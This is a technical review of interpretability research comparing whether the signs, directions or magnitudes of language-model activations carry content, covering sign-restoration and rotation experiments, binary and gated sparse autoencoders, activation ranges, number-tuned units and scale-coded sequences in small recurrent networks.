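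The strongest causal evidence for the role of signs comes from restoring them after corrupting the input. Nalagatla and colleagues gave eight models factual prompts and corrupted the subject token, which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the original signs of that token's hidden state at a single layer, but kept the corrupted magnitudes. In the first 15% of layers, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability. Random signs made the right answer even less likely than the corruption had.

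The recovery fell with depth because the information needed for the answer moved from the subject to other tokens. Three quarters of the way through the network, recovery ranged from 0% in Pythia-1.4B to 47% in Qwen3-32B.

Restoring signs also restores much of the direction. A Gaussian vector with the right signs but unrelated magnitudes would be about 50 degrees from the original, compared with about 90 degrees for an unrelated vector. The result shows that the signs are enough for the early layers to recover the answer, but not that relative magnitudes have no effect on the model's output. Restoring the original magnitudes while keeping the corrupted signs would be a useful comparison.

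The effect of a flip also depended on its depth in the network. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, flipping a concept's signs after layer 48 did not lower its logits, but flipping them after layer 60 did. The concept was about equally detectable at both depths. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that later layers reconstruct a damaged sign pattern from the rest of the text if enough layers remain after the flip.

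### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

Vardhan and Teja moved each hidden state the same Euclidean distance δ whether they changed its length or its direction. To change the length, they multiplied the vector by:

α = 1 ± δ / ‖h‖

They chose the plus or minus sign at random. To change the direction, they picked a random unit vector v at right angles to h and rotated h towards it:

h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v), with θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²))

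Here ĥ is h divided by its length. For a hidden state of length 20, a displacement of 5 can change the length to 15 or 25, or turn the vector by 14 degrees.

The main experiments used Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, whose hidden states have lengths of about 15 to 25 in the layers that were changed. The experiments applied the changes to every token at each of eight middle layers. The first measure was the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The loss was 4.107 before any changes. The second measure was subject-verb agreement, tested on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The unaltered model gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

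| Displacement | Angle at length 20 | Added loss, rotated | Added loss, rescaled | Agreement, rotated | Agreement, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3° | 0.368 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 2 | 6° | 0.983 | 0.042 | – | – |
| 5 | 14° | 3.757 | 0.700 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 29° | 7.061 | 3.262 | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 44° | 7.718 | 4.600 | 67.4% | 53.5% |

At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. The ratio fell as the displacement grew, partly because the damage from rotation levelled off. Rescaling did more damage to agreement than rotation did. At a displacement of 5, it lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation.

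The rotation also raised the loss by 3.757, equivalent to raising the model's perplexity from 61 to about 2,600. The model could barely predict text, but it still usually assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the right verb. This can happen because the loss depends on one token's probability relative to the whole vocabulary, while the agreement test only compares two nearly identical sentences. If damage lowers the probability of both sentences by a similar factor, their order stays the same.

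This does not explain why rescaling harms agreement so much. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deeply a word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure. They found a correlation of 0.142 between the two, which fell to 0.036 after rescaling but only to 0.126 after rotation. However, the original correlation accounts for only 2% of the variation in length. Changing lengths at random would also weaken any correlation with length, whether or not the model used it. Rescaling also changes the relative contributions of earlier and later layers, which agreement may depend on.

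In their probes, direction also carried more grammatical information than length. A probe choosing among six parts of speech was right 81.6% of the time when given the hidden state's direction, 82.3% when given the full vector and 29.7% when given only the length. In a second set of probes, at seven depths, removing the length lowered accuracy more, from an average of 91.6% for the full vector to 79.9% for direction. Length alone averaged 26.1%, not far above the 16.7% expected by chance.

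### How the damage spreads

To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja reran the altered model with some of its internal values replaced by those from an undamaged run. Replacing the attention outputs undid 28.4% of the damage from rotation and 15.2% of the damage from rescaling. Replacing the LayerNorm outputs undid 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. They concluded that changes in direction act largely through attention and changes in length partly through LayerNorm, though neither replacement undid more than about 30% of the damage.

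These percentages are shares of very different loss increases. Rotation had raised the loss by about 3.6 and rescaling by about 0.7, so replacing the LayerNorm outputs lowered the loss by 0.49 after rotation and by 0.20 after rescaling. In absolute terms, both repairs lowered the loss more in the rotated model.

LayerNorm removes any change that only rescales a vector. A change in a hidden state's length can therefore affect what a later block computes only indirectly, after a block adds something to the rescaled vector and the sum points in a different direction than it would have without the rescaling.

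The results differed in other models. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, rotation by a displacement of 2 raised the loss 32.7 times as much as rescaling did, but here replacing attention outputs helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja regard this as a critical limit on their findings and suspect that the type of normalisation is the cause.

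One RMSNorm model is too few to establish that switching from LayerNorm to RMSNorm reverses the result, since TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in its training and in other parts of its design. Both kinds of normalization remove length, so it is not obvious why switching would have this effect. The reversal could instead come from a difference in the length of the two models' hidden states, but Vardhan and Teja do not report these lengths for TinyLlama. A displacement of 2 would change the length of a vector by a tenth if its length were 20, but by half if its length were 4. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes found concepts in the direction of hidden states in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which all use RMSNorm, and this is also evidence against a general reversal.

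### Comparing signs with rotations

A random rotation of 14 degrees ruined Pythia's predictions. Replacing a hidden state with its signs left much of the output of four other models intact, even though this turns a Gaussian vector by 37 degrees. The reason may be that signs carry the content, since the replacement preserves all of them and a random rotation of 14 degrees reverses about 8%. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and those differences could explain the results on their own.

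| | Signs only | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters | Pythia-410M |
| Place of the change | Last hidden state | Eight middle layers |
| Angle of each change | 37° if Gaussian | 14° at displacement 5 and length 20 |
| Main measure | Model's first choice still in the top five | Loss |

The number of changes alone could account for most of the difference in angle. Random rotations in a high-dimensional space turn a vector in nearly perpendicular directions, so the cosines of their angles approximately multiply. Eight rotations of 14.4 degrees give a total cosine of 0.969⁸, or 0.78, which is an angle of 39 degrees. Even if the layers in between had left the error unchanged, the hidden state would have turned about as far as binarisation turns a Gaussian vector.

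The layers amplified the displacement. Vardhan and Teja found that the distance between the altered and original hidden states grew from 5 at the first altered layer to 35.9 at the last. Eight displacements of 5 in unrelated directions would have added up to only 14. If the original and altered hidden states were both 25 long, the top of the reported range, a distance of 35.9 would put them 92 degrees apart, so their directions would be almost unrelated.

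Nalagatla and colleagues changed the last hidden state, so no later layer could amplify the error. Only the final readout followed, which computes each token's score as a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, so many small errors cancel. Their restoration experiment did alter early layers, but it changed only one token at one layer, and the rest of the network could then use the repaired state.

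The errors also point in different directions. A random rotation is equally likely to turn the hidden state in any direction at right angles to it, including some in which hidden states don't normally vary. Binarisation enlarges weak coordinates and shrinks strong ones, so its error depends on the vector. This error could do less harm than a random one of the same size if the weak coordinates hardly affect the output, or more if a few very large coordinates are important. Vardhan and Teja also note that hidden states are far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

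The contrast looks even sharper because the two papers use different measures. A token can stay in the top five while its probability falls from 90% to 10%, which would add 2.2 to its loss. Nalagatla and colleagues do not report the loss for their sign-only predictions, and Vardhan and Teja do not report how often the original prediction stayed in the top five. Vardhan and Teja's agreement test did use a measure that depends only on order, and a rotation of 14 degrees had little effect on it.

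Neither experiment appears to have been repeated by an independent group. A direct test would make a single change to one model's last hidden state, either keeping only its signs (binarisation) or rotating it in a random direction by the angle that binarisation produces, and then measure the loss and the ranking of tokens. For a Gaussian vector, the random rotation would reverse about a fifth of the signs. If signs carry content beyond their contribution to direction, the random rotation should do more damage than binarisation.

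## Whether a learned feature's strength adds meaning to its being on

The distinction between pattern and magnitude also applies to the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. If the list of active features carried all the meaning, researchers could set every active feature's strength to 1 without losing meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder assigns strengths

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activation vector x. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard design as:

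f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f holds one strength for each learned feature, and there are many more features than coordinates in x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Another way to limit the number of active features is to keep only the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero, as *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) did with images. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. A skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output.

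With k = 32, the reconstruction depends on which 32 features are on and on the real-valued strength of each. Researchers often name a feature based on its strongest examples, and the name may not fit the weak ones. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature that fires inside Python docstrings when its activation is in the top 70% of its range. In the bottom 30%, it also fires in many kinds of text unrelated to code.

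### Interpretability at different strengths

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how recognisable features are at different strengths. They trained autoencoders with k = 32 on four layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and divided each feature's activations into deciles from weakest to strongest. An evaluator saw five passages, four from the same decile and one "intruder" that did not activate the feature, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

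Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. Their accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest activations than on the weakest, but was well above chance even on the weakest. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile, so weak activations are not always noise.

In a second test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, its deciles would look alike and the evaluator could only guess, with a 20% chance of being right. Llama 3.1 70B identified a weak passage 51% of the time when the other four were among the strongest. Paulo and Belrose therefore rule out that most of these features are both binary and limited to one meaning.

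The results gave no clear evidence of graded features either. If strength measured the degree of a single property, a strong passage among weak ones should be about as easy to spot as a weak one among strong ones. Llama found the strong passage only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the strong passages resemble each other while the weak ones vary, so a strong passage doesn't stand out among weak ones. Some weak activations may also be interference from other features with overlapping directions. If so, a feature's strength indicates how likely its usual meaning is to apply.

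### Forcing every strength to 0 or 1

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguous weak activations by adding one step to a top-k autoencoder:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + b_dec

Binarise sets every positive strength to 1, although the top-k step still uses strength to choose which features are on. Binarise is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent from adjusting the encoder. Training therefore replaced this slope with that of a sigmoid, a smooth curve.

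The experiment used binary and continuous skip-transcoders trained on SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. To score a feature, Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation from 40 passages that activated it at different strengths, then used the explanation to classify 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature. In the detection test, Llama judged whether anything in a passage activated the feature, and in the fuzzing test, whether a highlighted token did. Both tests were scored with F1.

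In the 135-million-parameter model, binary features matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every value of k, as long as each feature counted equally. But when Quirke and colleagues put the transcoders' output back into the language model, the binary versions raised next-token loss more than the continuous ones did.

Weighting each feature by how often it fires eliminated the advantage in interpretability. Some binary features in layer 9 fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. With k = 32, a feature that is on for half of all tokens accounts for about 1.6% of all firings. It counts 5,000 times as much in the weighted average as a feature that is on for one token in 10,000.

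The very frequent features tended to score low. One fired in passages about loan approval, cinnamon for weight loss, a cyclone and the US Capitol visitor centre. With weighting, the continuous features came out slightly ahead.

The scores may be too high. One binary feature with a perfect score responded to words about searching but stayed off for several other uses of the same words. This did not lower its score because the test drew its non-activating passages at random, and few of them would mention searching.

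### Other explanations for the frequent features

Quirke and colleagues suggest that when they removed the strengths, the information in weak activations moved into the frequent, uninterpretable features. They conclude that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate from neural activations, though they say they cannot prove it. They do not report checking whether the frequent binary features fire on the tokens where the continuous features are weak, which could directly support the suggestion that the information moved.

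Their results for the larger model are a reason for doubt. The table gives the scores for skip-transcoders with k = 32 in SmolLM2-1.7B, averaged over four layers.

| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features weighted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, features weighted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

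Binary features do better on all four measures, including the two weighted by frequency. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that frequent features don't necessarily cancel out the benefit of binarisation. The larger model's transcoders also used a different optimiser, so the improvement may not be due to model size.

The difficulty of training binary coders is a plausible part of the explanation. Nearly all the features of the binary autoencoders fell out of use when trained with Adam, the optimiser used for most of the smaller model's coders, so Quirke and colleagues had to switch optimisers. They warn that some of their other coders also had many dead features, which never fire. If much of a coder's dictionary is dead, the remaining features have to cover more kinds of text and will fire more often.

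A binary code may also need features that are often on to represent graded quantities. Suppose a model stores a quantity between 0 and 3 along one direction. A continuous autoencoder can represent it with the strength of one feature, while a binary one might use three features that switch on above 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If the value is usually above 0.5, the first feature will be on for most tokens. It means that the value is above 0.5, but a person who sees only the passages that activate it may not see what they have in common.

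The frequent features probably do contribute to prediction. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by interpretability and divided them into groups with roughly the same total number of firings. Removing any one group raised the loss by nearly the same amount, except for two groups of very interpretable features, whose removal raised it more. Per firing, the uninterpretable features therefore contributed about as much to prediction as most others.

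Ordinary autoencoders also have frequently active features that are uninterpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the intruder test to features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and found that almost none in the high-frequency band had a clear meaning. Binarisation may therefore increase the number of such features without being their original cause.

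### Binary features as inputs to classifiers

Sparse probing tests whether a classifier that uses only a few features can detect a concept. Quirke and colleagues write that binary skip-transcoders did worse than continuous ones on this test until both were fine-tuned to bring the language model's predictions closer to its original ones. Their results table for SmolLM2-135M is inconsistent with this claim.

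| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the binary transcoders averaged 69.0 and the continuous ones 67.3. The binary transcoders were ahead in three of the four layers and behind in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning.

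A second binary version, which divides the features into k groups and switches on the strongest in each, scored 69.5 in layer 0 without fine-tuning. This is level with the continuous transcoder, so binary features do not necessarily lead to the low score seen in layer 0.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, binarised features only after the autoencoders were trained. They used autoencoders with continuous feature strengths from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each text, they summed each feature's strengths over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1. They then trained linear classifiers to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

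Classifiers trained on the binarised features beat classifiers trained on the model's hidden state or on word counts. They did about as well as the best classifiers that kept the strengths of only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token. However, when Gallifant and colleagues binarised those selected features, performance could fall. A classifier with thousands of features can probably make up for the missing strengths more easily than one with a small selection.

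Strength still affects these binary values because it determines whether the total exceeds the threshold. A feature with strength 0.4 on each of three tokens gets a 1, while one with strength 0.9 on a single token gets a 0. The labels were also simple yes-or-no judgements, which require little detail.

### Binary features without a fixed limit

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use binary features without a top-k step. A feature is on if its weighted sum is at least zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. To keep features rare, they add a penalty based on entropy:

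−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of hidden states in a batch for which the first feature is on, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other features. A feature that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07 to the sum, and one that is on half the time adds 0.5. Another penalty discourages features from switching on together.

Cho and colleagues report that their autoencoder has no dense features, meaning features that are on for a large share of inputs. If so, the frequent features in Quirke and colleagues' coders came from the training method rather than from binarisation. But the two groups may be counting different things. Cho and colleagues rank features by "burstiness", which is high when a feature is in its less common state, so a feature that is on for 90% of inputs is bursty when it is off. If their frequency counts use this measure, a feature that is nearly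 always on would look rare.

Cho and colleagues compared their binary autoencoder with other autoencoders on four layers of Llama 3.2-1B and one of Llama 3.2-3B. In layer 11 of the 1B model, the binary autoencoder had 5,464 active features with an average interpretability score of 0.360, and a top-k autoencoder had 3,417 with an average of 0.440. They attribute the lower average to complex features that are hard to put into words. They also report no significant difference in reconstruction error, but the binary autoencoder's error was 25% to 100% higher than the top-k autoencoder's in all five layers.

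They then restored graded strengths in steps by combining several binary values into one number. Two bits, for example, give strengths of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The table shows the effect in layer 11.

| Bits per feature | Possible strengths | Reconstruction error | Active features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
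| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Allowing sixteen possible strengths instead of two reduced the error by 40% and slightly raised the average score. This is some evidence against the worry that graded strengths make features harder to interpret. But the score covers only tokens on which a feature is among the most active, so it would miss ambiguity in weak activations.

The number of active features also fell by almost half. Cho and colleagues explain that the binary autoencoder splits a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several on-off features, and that the additional bits merge these again. This fits the idea that binary coders need extra features for graded quantities. It also means that a longer list of on-off features can sometimes carry the same information as feature strengths.

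### Separating the gate from the strength

Gated autoencoders keep continuous strengths but determine separately whether a feature is on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed them to correct shrinkage, the underestimation of feature strengths that occurs because the standard training loss penalises strength as well as the number of active features. Suppose one feature with a strength of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 1. If the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5, half the correct strength.

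Their design computes a gate and a magnitude for each feature and multiplies them:

gate = 1 if w·(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0

magnitude = ReLU(s w·(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The gate and the magnitude use the same weights w, but the magnitude has its own scale s and constant b_mag. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. If s is 1, b_mag is 0 and b_gate is −2, a weighted sum of 1.5 leaves the feature off, while a sum of 2.5 gives it a strength of 2.5. A standard ReLU feature with a constant of −2 would have a strength of only 0.5 for a sum of 2.5. A gated feature can therefore stay off for weak matches without having its strength reduced for strong ones.

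Gated autoencoders removed the shrinkage and typically needed half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality. To see how much of the gain came from better strengths, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard autoencoder, froze its directions and retrained only the scale and offset of its strengths. This also removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement, so learning better directions and choosing the right features mattered more than correcting the strengths. The experiment does not show that strengths are unnecessary, because even the uncorrected autoencoder kept their relative sizes.

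The evidence is inconclusive on whether cutting off weak activations makes features easier to interpret. It might, since weak activations are the hardest to understand. In a blind comparison, raters judged 342 features from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B as uninterpretable (0), possibly interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Features from gated autoencoders, which cut off weak activations, scored 0.13 points higher on average than features from ungated ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters looked mainly at each feature's strongest examples, where the gate should matter least.

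*Gemma Scope* likewise reports little difference between gated, top-k and JumpReLU designs in Gemma 2 9B, whether measured with human raters or automated explanations. JumpReLU sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero.

### Strengths with a sign

All the autoencoders above allow only zero or positive strengths, so they need two features for a pair of opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, also allow negative strengths. A feature is positive above one threshold, negative below another and zero in between. With 16,384 signed features, they reconstructed activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B about as well as a gated autoencoder with 32,768 features.

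The trained features were usually clearly on or off. On average, fewer than one token in a thousand fell close to a feature's threshold. A feature typically switched on at between a fifth and two thirds of its usual strength, so very weak activations were rare.

The two signs of a feature rarely had opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues had two language models judge passages from the positive and negative sides of 150 features, without showing them labels or strengths. The judges agreed on 135 items and saw a coherent opposition in only two of those. They judged the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% when sides from different features were paired at random. If a feature's two sides are unrelated, knowing only that it is on would not be enough to tell what it means, because its sign determines which meaning applies.

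They also tested whether strength affects the model's output. They replaced a feature's strength a with a new value a* and left the rest of the activation vector unchanged:

x′ = x + (a* − a)d

Here d is the feature's direction. The new values covered most of the feature's natural range on both sides of zero. The effect on next-token predictions generally grew steadily with strength. The most positive and most negative values usually changed the predictions in opposite ways, with an average score of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite. For random directions, the score was between −0.35 and −0.49, so moving either way along them changed the predictions in partly similar ways.

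This is better evidence than ordinary steering that strength affects the model, because the values stayed within the feature's natural range. It does not show that strengths of 2 and 4 represent different properties of the text, and Paulo and Belrose found no clear evidence that they do.

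## Cases in which magnitude itself carries the content

In several experiments described so far, magnitudes ranked units by importance or indicated how likely it was that a feature's usual meaning applied. Some researchers make the stronger claim that different values of one unit, or different lengths of one vector, represent different things. Where that is true, keeping only the signs or the on-off pattern erases content.

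### Activation ranges of single units

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose that when a unit responds to several concepts, each concept has its own range of values. Their units are coordinates of the hidden state, so activations can be negative. They took texts with existing class labels, such as news stories about sports or business, and treated each class as a concept. In the late layers, a coordinate's values for one class roughly followed a Gaussian curve, and different classes often had different means on the same coordinate.

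The range for a concept extends 2.5 standard deviations (σ) to either side of its mean (μ):

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

For a Gaussian, this covers about 99% of the values. To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one target class while still recognising the others. They chose the coordinates with the largest average magnitudes for the target class, taking half of all coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. They then either set these coordinates to zero for every text or set each one to zero only when its value fell within its range for the target class. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

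| Model and dataset | Target class, whole coordinate | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole coordinate | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, article types | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
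| Llama, article types | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Silencing only the range harmed the target class about as much as silencing the whole coordinate, but harmed the other classes less. It also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text, raising perplexity from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 when whole coordinates were silenced. But the other classes in Llama still lost 48 to 66 points, so the ranges were far from specific to one concept.

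The experiment's design also favours the ranges. Nearly all of the target class's values lie within its range, so the two interventions are almost identical for texts of that class. For other texts, silencing the range changes fewer values, so it should do less damage whether or not the range carries the concept.

Whether a range identifies a concept depends on how much the distributions overlap. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 6 for sports stories and 8 for business stories, both with a standard deviation of 1. The sports range runs from 3.5 to 8.5 and includes 69% of the business values. A value of 7 is equally likely for either class. The coordinate still carries information, because a random business story has a higher value than a random sports story 92% of the time. But a value within the sports range is only weak evidence that a story is about sports.

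The overlaps varied greatly between models. For the 14 article types in BERT, only 8% of the comparisons between two classes on one coordinate showed an overlap of more than half, compared with 76% for emotions in Llama. In these data, a range of activation values often correlates with a concept but is not exclusive to it. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that partial overlap prevents their method from fully separating the concepts on a unit.

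If each concept had its own direction, the classes would also be expected to have different means on one coordinate. If the sports direction has an entry of 6 for this coordinate and the business direction an entry of 8, the two classes will have those means. Many other features would add small contributions that spread the values around each mean, and sums of such contributions tend to be Gaussian. The ranges are therefore compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. They do show that a coordinate's sign can fail to distinguish two classes, since 6 and 8 are both positive.

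A more direct test of the proposal would be to move values from one concept's range to another's and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Setting values to zero is a less direct test because zero may itself lie within some concept's range.

### Units tuned to numbers

Numbers are a natural place to look for a magnitude code, because a larger activation could stand for a larger number. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for one as part of an audit of 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of the units inside its MLP blocks. Using some of the numbers, they picked the unit whose activation correlated most strongly with n. On the remaining numbers, that unit's correlation with n was between 0.68 and 0.98,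 depending on the model.

Number frequency could also produce a correlation this high, because small numbers are more common in text than large ones. If the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n, the logarithm of that frequency correlates with n at −0.91 over this range. A unit that tracked only how common a number is could therefore score as well as many of the units in the audit.

Frequency could also explain why a model would use a magnitude code. Suppose the model represents n by a value φ(n) between 0 and 1 and reads this value with a fixed amount of noise. It can distinguish neighbouring numbers best where φ rises steeply, but the total rise cannot exceed 1. Wu and colleagues show that, if errors on common numbers cost more, the best code has a slope proportional to each number's frequency p(n):

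φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

When frequencies are proportional to 1/n, φ(n) grows like log n, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much of the scale as the step from 20 to 40. This scale is optimal for an idealised model with a single value, and the audit found that real units only partly follow it.

The activations of some units rise or fall steadily with the number, while those of others peak at a particular number. The activation of one steadily rising unit is enough to estimate the number. A unit that peaks at 18 may have the same activation for 14 and 22, so telling them apart requires other units with different peaks. With enough of these units, one could identify the number by finding the most active one, and the exact magnitudes would matter less.

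How common each kind appears to be depends on how researchers select the units. Ranking units by their correlation with n finds only those that steadily rise or fall. A symmetrical curve that peaks in the middle of the range has zero correlation with n, even if the unit tracks the number precisely. The figures of 0.68 to 0.98 come from such a ranking, so they provide no evidence about peaked units.

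Wu and colleagues therefore also ranked units by how well a quadratic curve, which can have a peak, predicted their activations for held-out numbers. None of the top units in the first ranking were peaked in any model. In the second ranking, 17% to 43% of the top 30 units were peaked in the Llama models, but at most 10% were in the Qwen models. These percentages depend on how pronounced a peak has to be to count.

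They compared each unit's activations for numerals such as "17" with those for the matching words, such as "seventeen", to check whether peaked units respond to the number or just to particular digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two formats was 0.59 to 0.70. Randomly chosen units in the same models averaged 0.30 to 0.51, so only part of this agreement is specific to number units. In the Qwen models, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. This comparison doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation for the steadily rising units, because small numbers are common in both formats.

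The audit also gives reason for caution about the study of concept ranges. In one representative model, the best single units for concepts such as "Paris" seemed to separate the concept from other text by about 6 standard deviations. On new data, the separation fell to about 2, the same as between the sports and business stories in the example above. Forcing such a unit to a high value degraded the model's output without producing the concept, while adding a direction that involved many units produced it. The number tests included no interventions, so it is unknown whether the models use the number units when they calculate.

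### Positions stored by scale

The clearest example of a magnitude code comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store everything they have read in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens in order. There were 30 possible tokens, and the networks' vectors had between 48 and 1,024 coordinates. All the networks learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

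To repeat a sequence, a network must store the order of its tokens. The smallest networks used roughly the same direction for a token in every position and stored later tokens at a smaller scale. Giving each position its own set of directions would need 270 directions for 30 tokens in nine positions.

Csordás and colleagues built a simplified version in which each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the one before. The vector for a three-token sequence is:

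h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

Suppose there are only two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The eight possible sequences then produce these vectors.

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| AAA | (1.56, 0) |
| AAB | (1.40, 0.16) |
| ABA | (1.16, 0.40) |
| ABB | (1.00, 0.56) |
| BAA | (0.56, 1.00) |
| BAB | (0.40, 1.16) |
| BBA | (0.16, 1.40) |
| BBB | (0, 1.56) |

The network recovers the sequence by removing one token at a time, starting with the one stored at the largest scale. For ABA, the first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting A at full scale leaves (0.16, 0.40), so the next token is B. Subtracting B at a scale of 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), so the last token is A. This works because the later tokens' scales always add up to less than the current token's scale, which is true whenever each scale is less than half of the one before.

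A linear probe can read the first token from these vectors, because the first coordinate is at least 1 when that token is A and at most 0.56 when it is B. It cannot read the third token, which alternates between A and B going down the table while the first coordinate falls steadily and the second rises. A weighted sum of the coordinates can only separate the top of the table from the bottom, so no threshold on that sum can tell whether the third token is A or B.

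Binarisation would destroy most of the content, since six of the eight sequences have the same on-off pattern. Dividing each vector by its magnitude would lose less, because the eight vectors all point in different directions. Sequences of different lengths can be harder to tell apart after this division. A, AA and AAA give (1, 0), (1.4, 0) and (1.56, 0), which differ only in magnitude.

The trained networks were similarly hard to probe. In those with 64 coordinates, a linear probe recovered the sequence with 1% accuracy and a small nonlinear network with 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time, as in the example, reached 97%. Decoding does not strictly require feeding each recovered token back in, although Csordás and colleagues argue that it does. A second recurrent network without that feedback still reached 25%, and every sequence in the example has its own vector, so the vector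 determines the sequence.

They also changed the stored sequences. To replace the token at one position, they subtracted the old token's vector from the network's state and added the new token's, both multiplied by a learned scale for that position. They then checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence.

| Coordinates | Swapping separate directions for each position | Swapping tokens at a learned scale |
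|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

Only the method based on scale worked on the small networks. It also worked on the large networks, which store positions in separate directions, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses scale. The case for a scale code in the small networks also depends on the failure of the method based on separate directions. The scale method learns a different scale for each coordinate, so a token in the fourth position need not be an exact shrunken copy of the same token in the first.

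Small size was only part of the cause. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, so they could not peel off one token at a time. With 64 coordinates, these networks still solved the task, and a linear probe now decoded the sequences with 89% accuracy.

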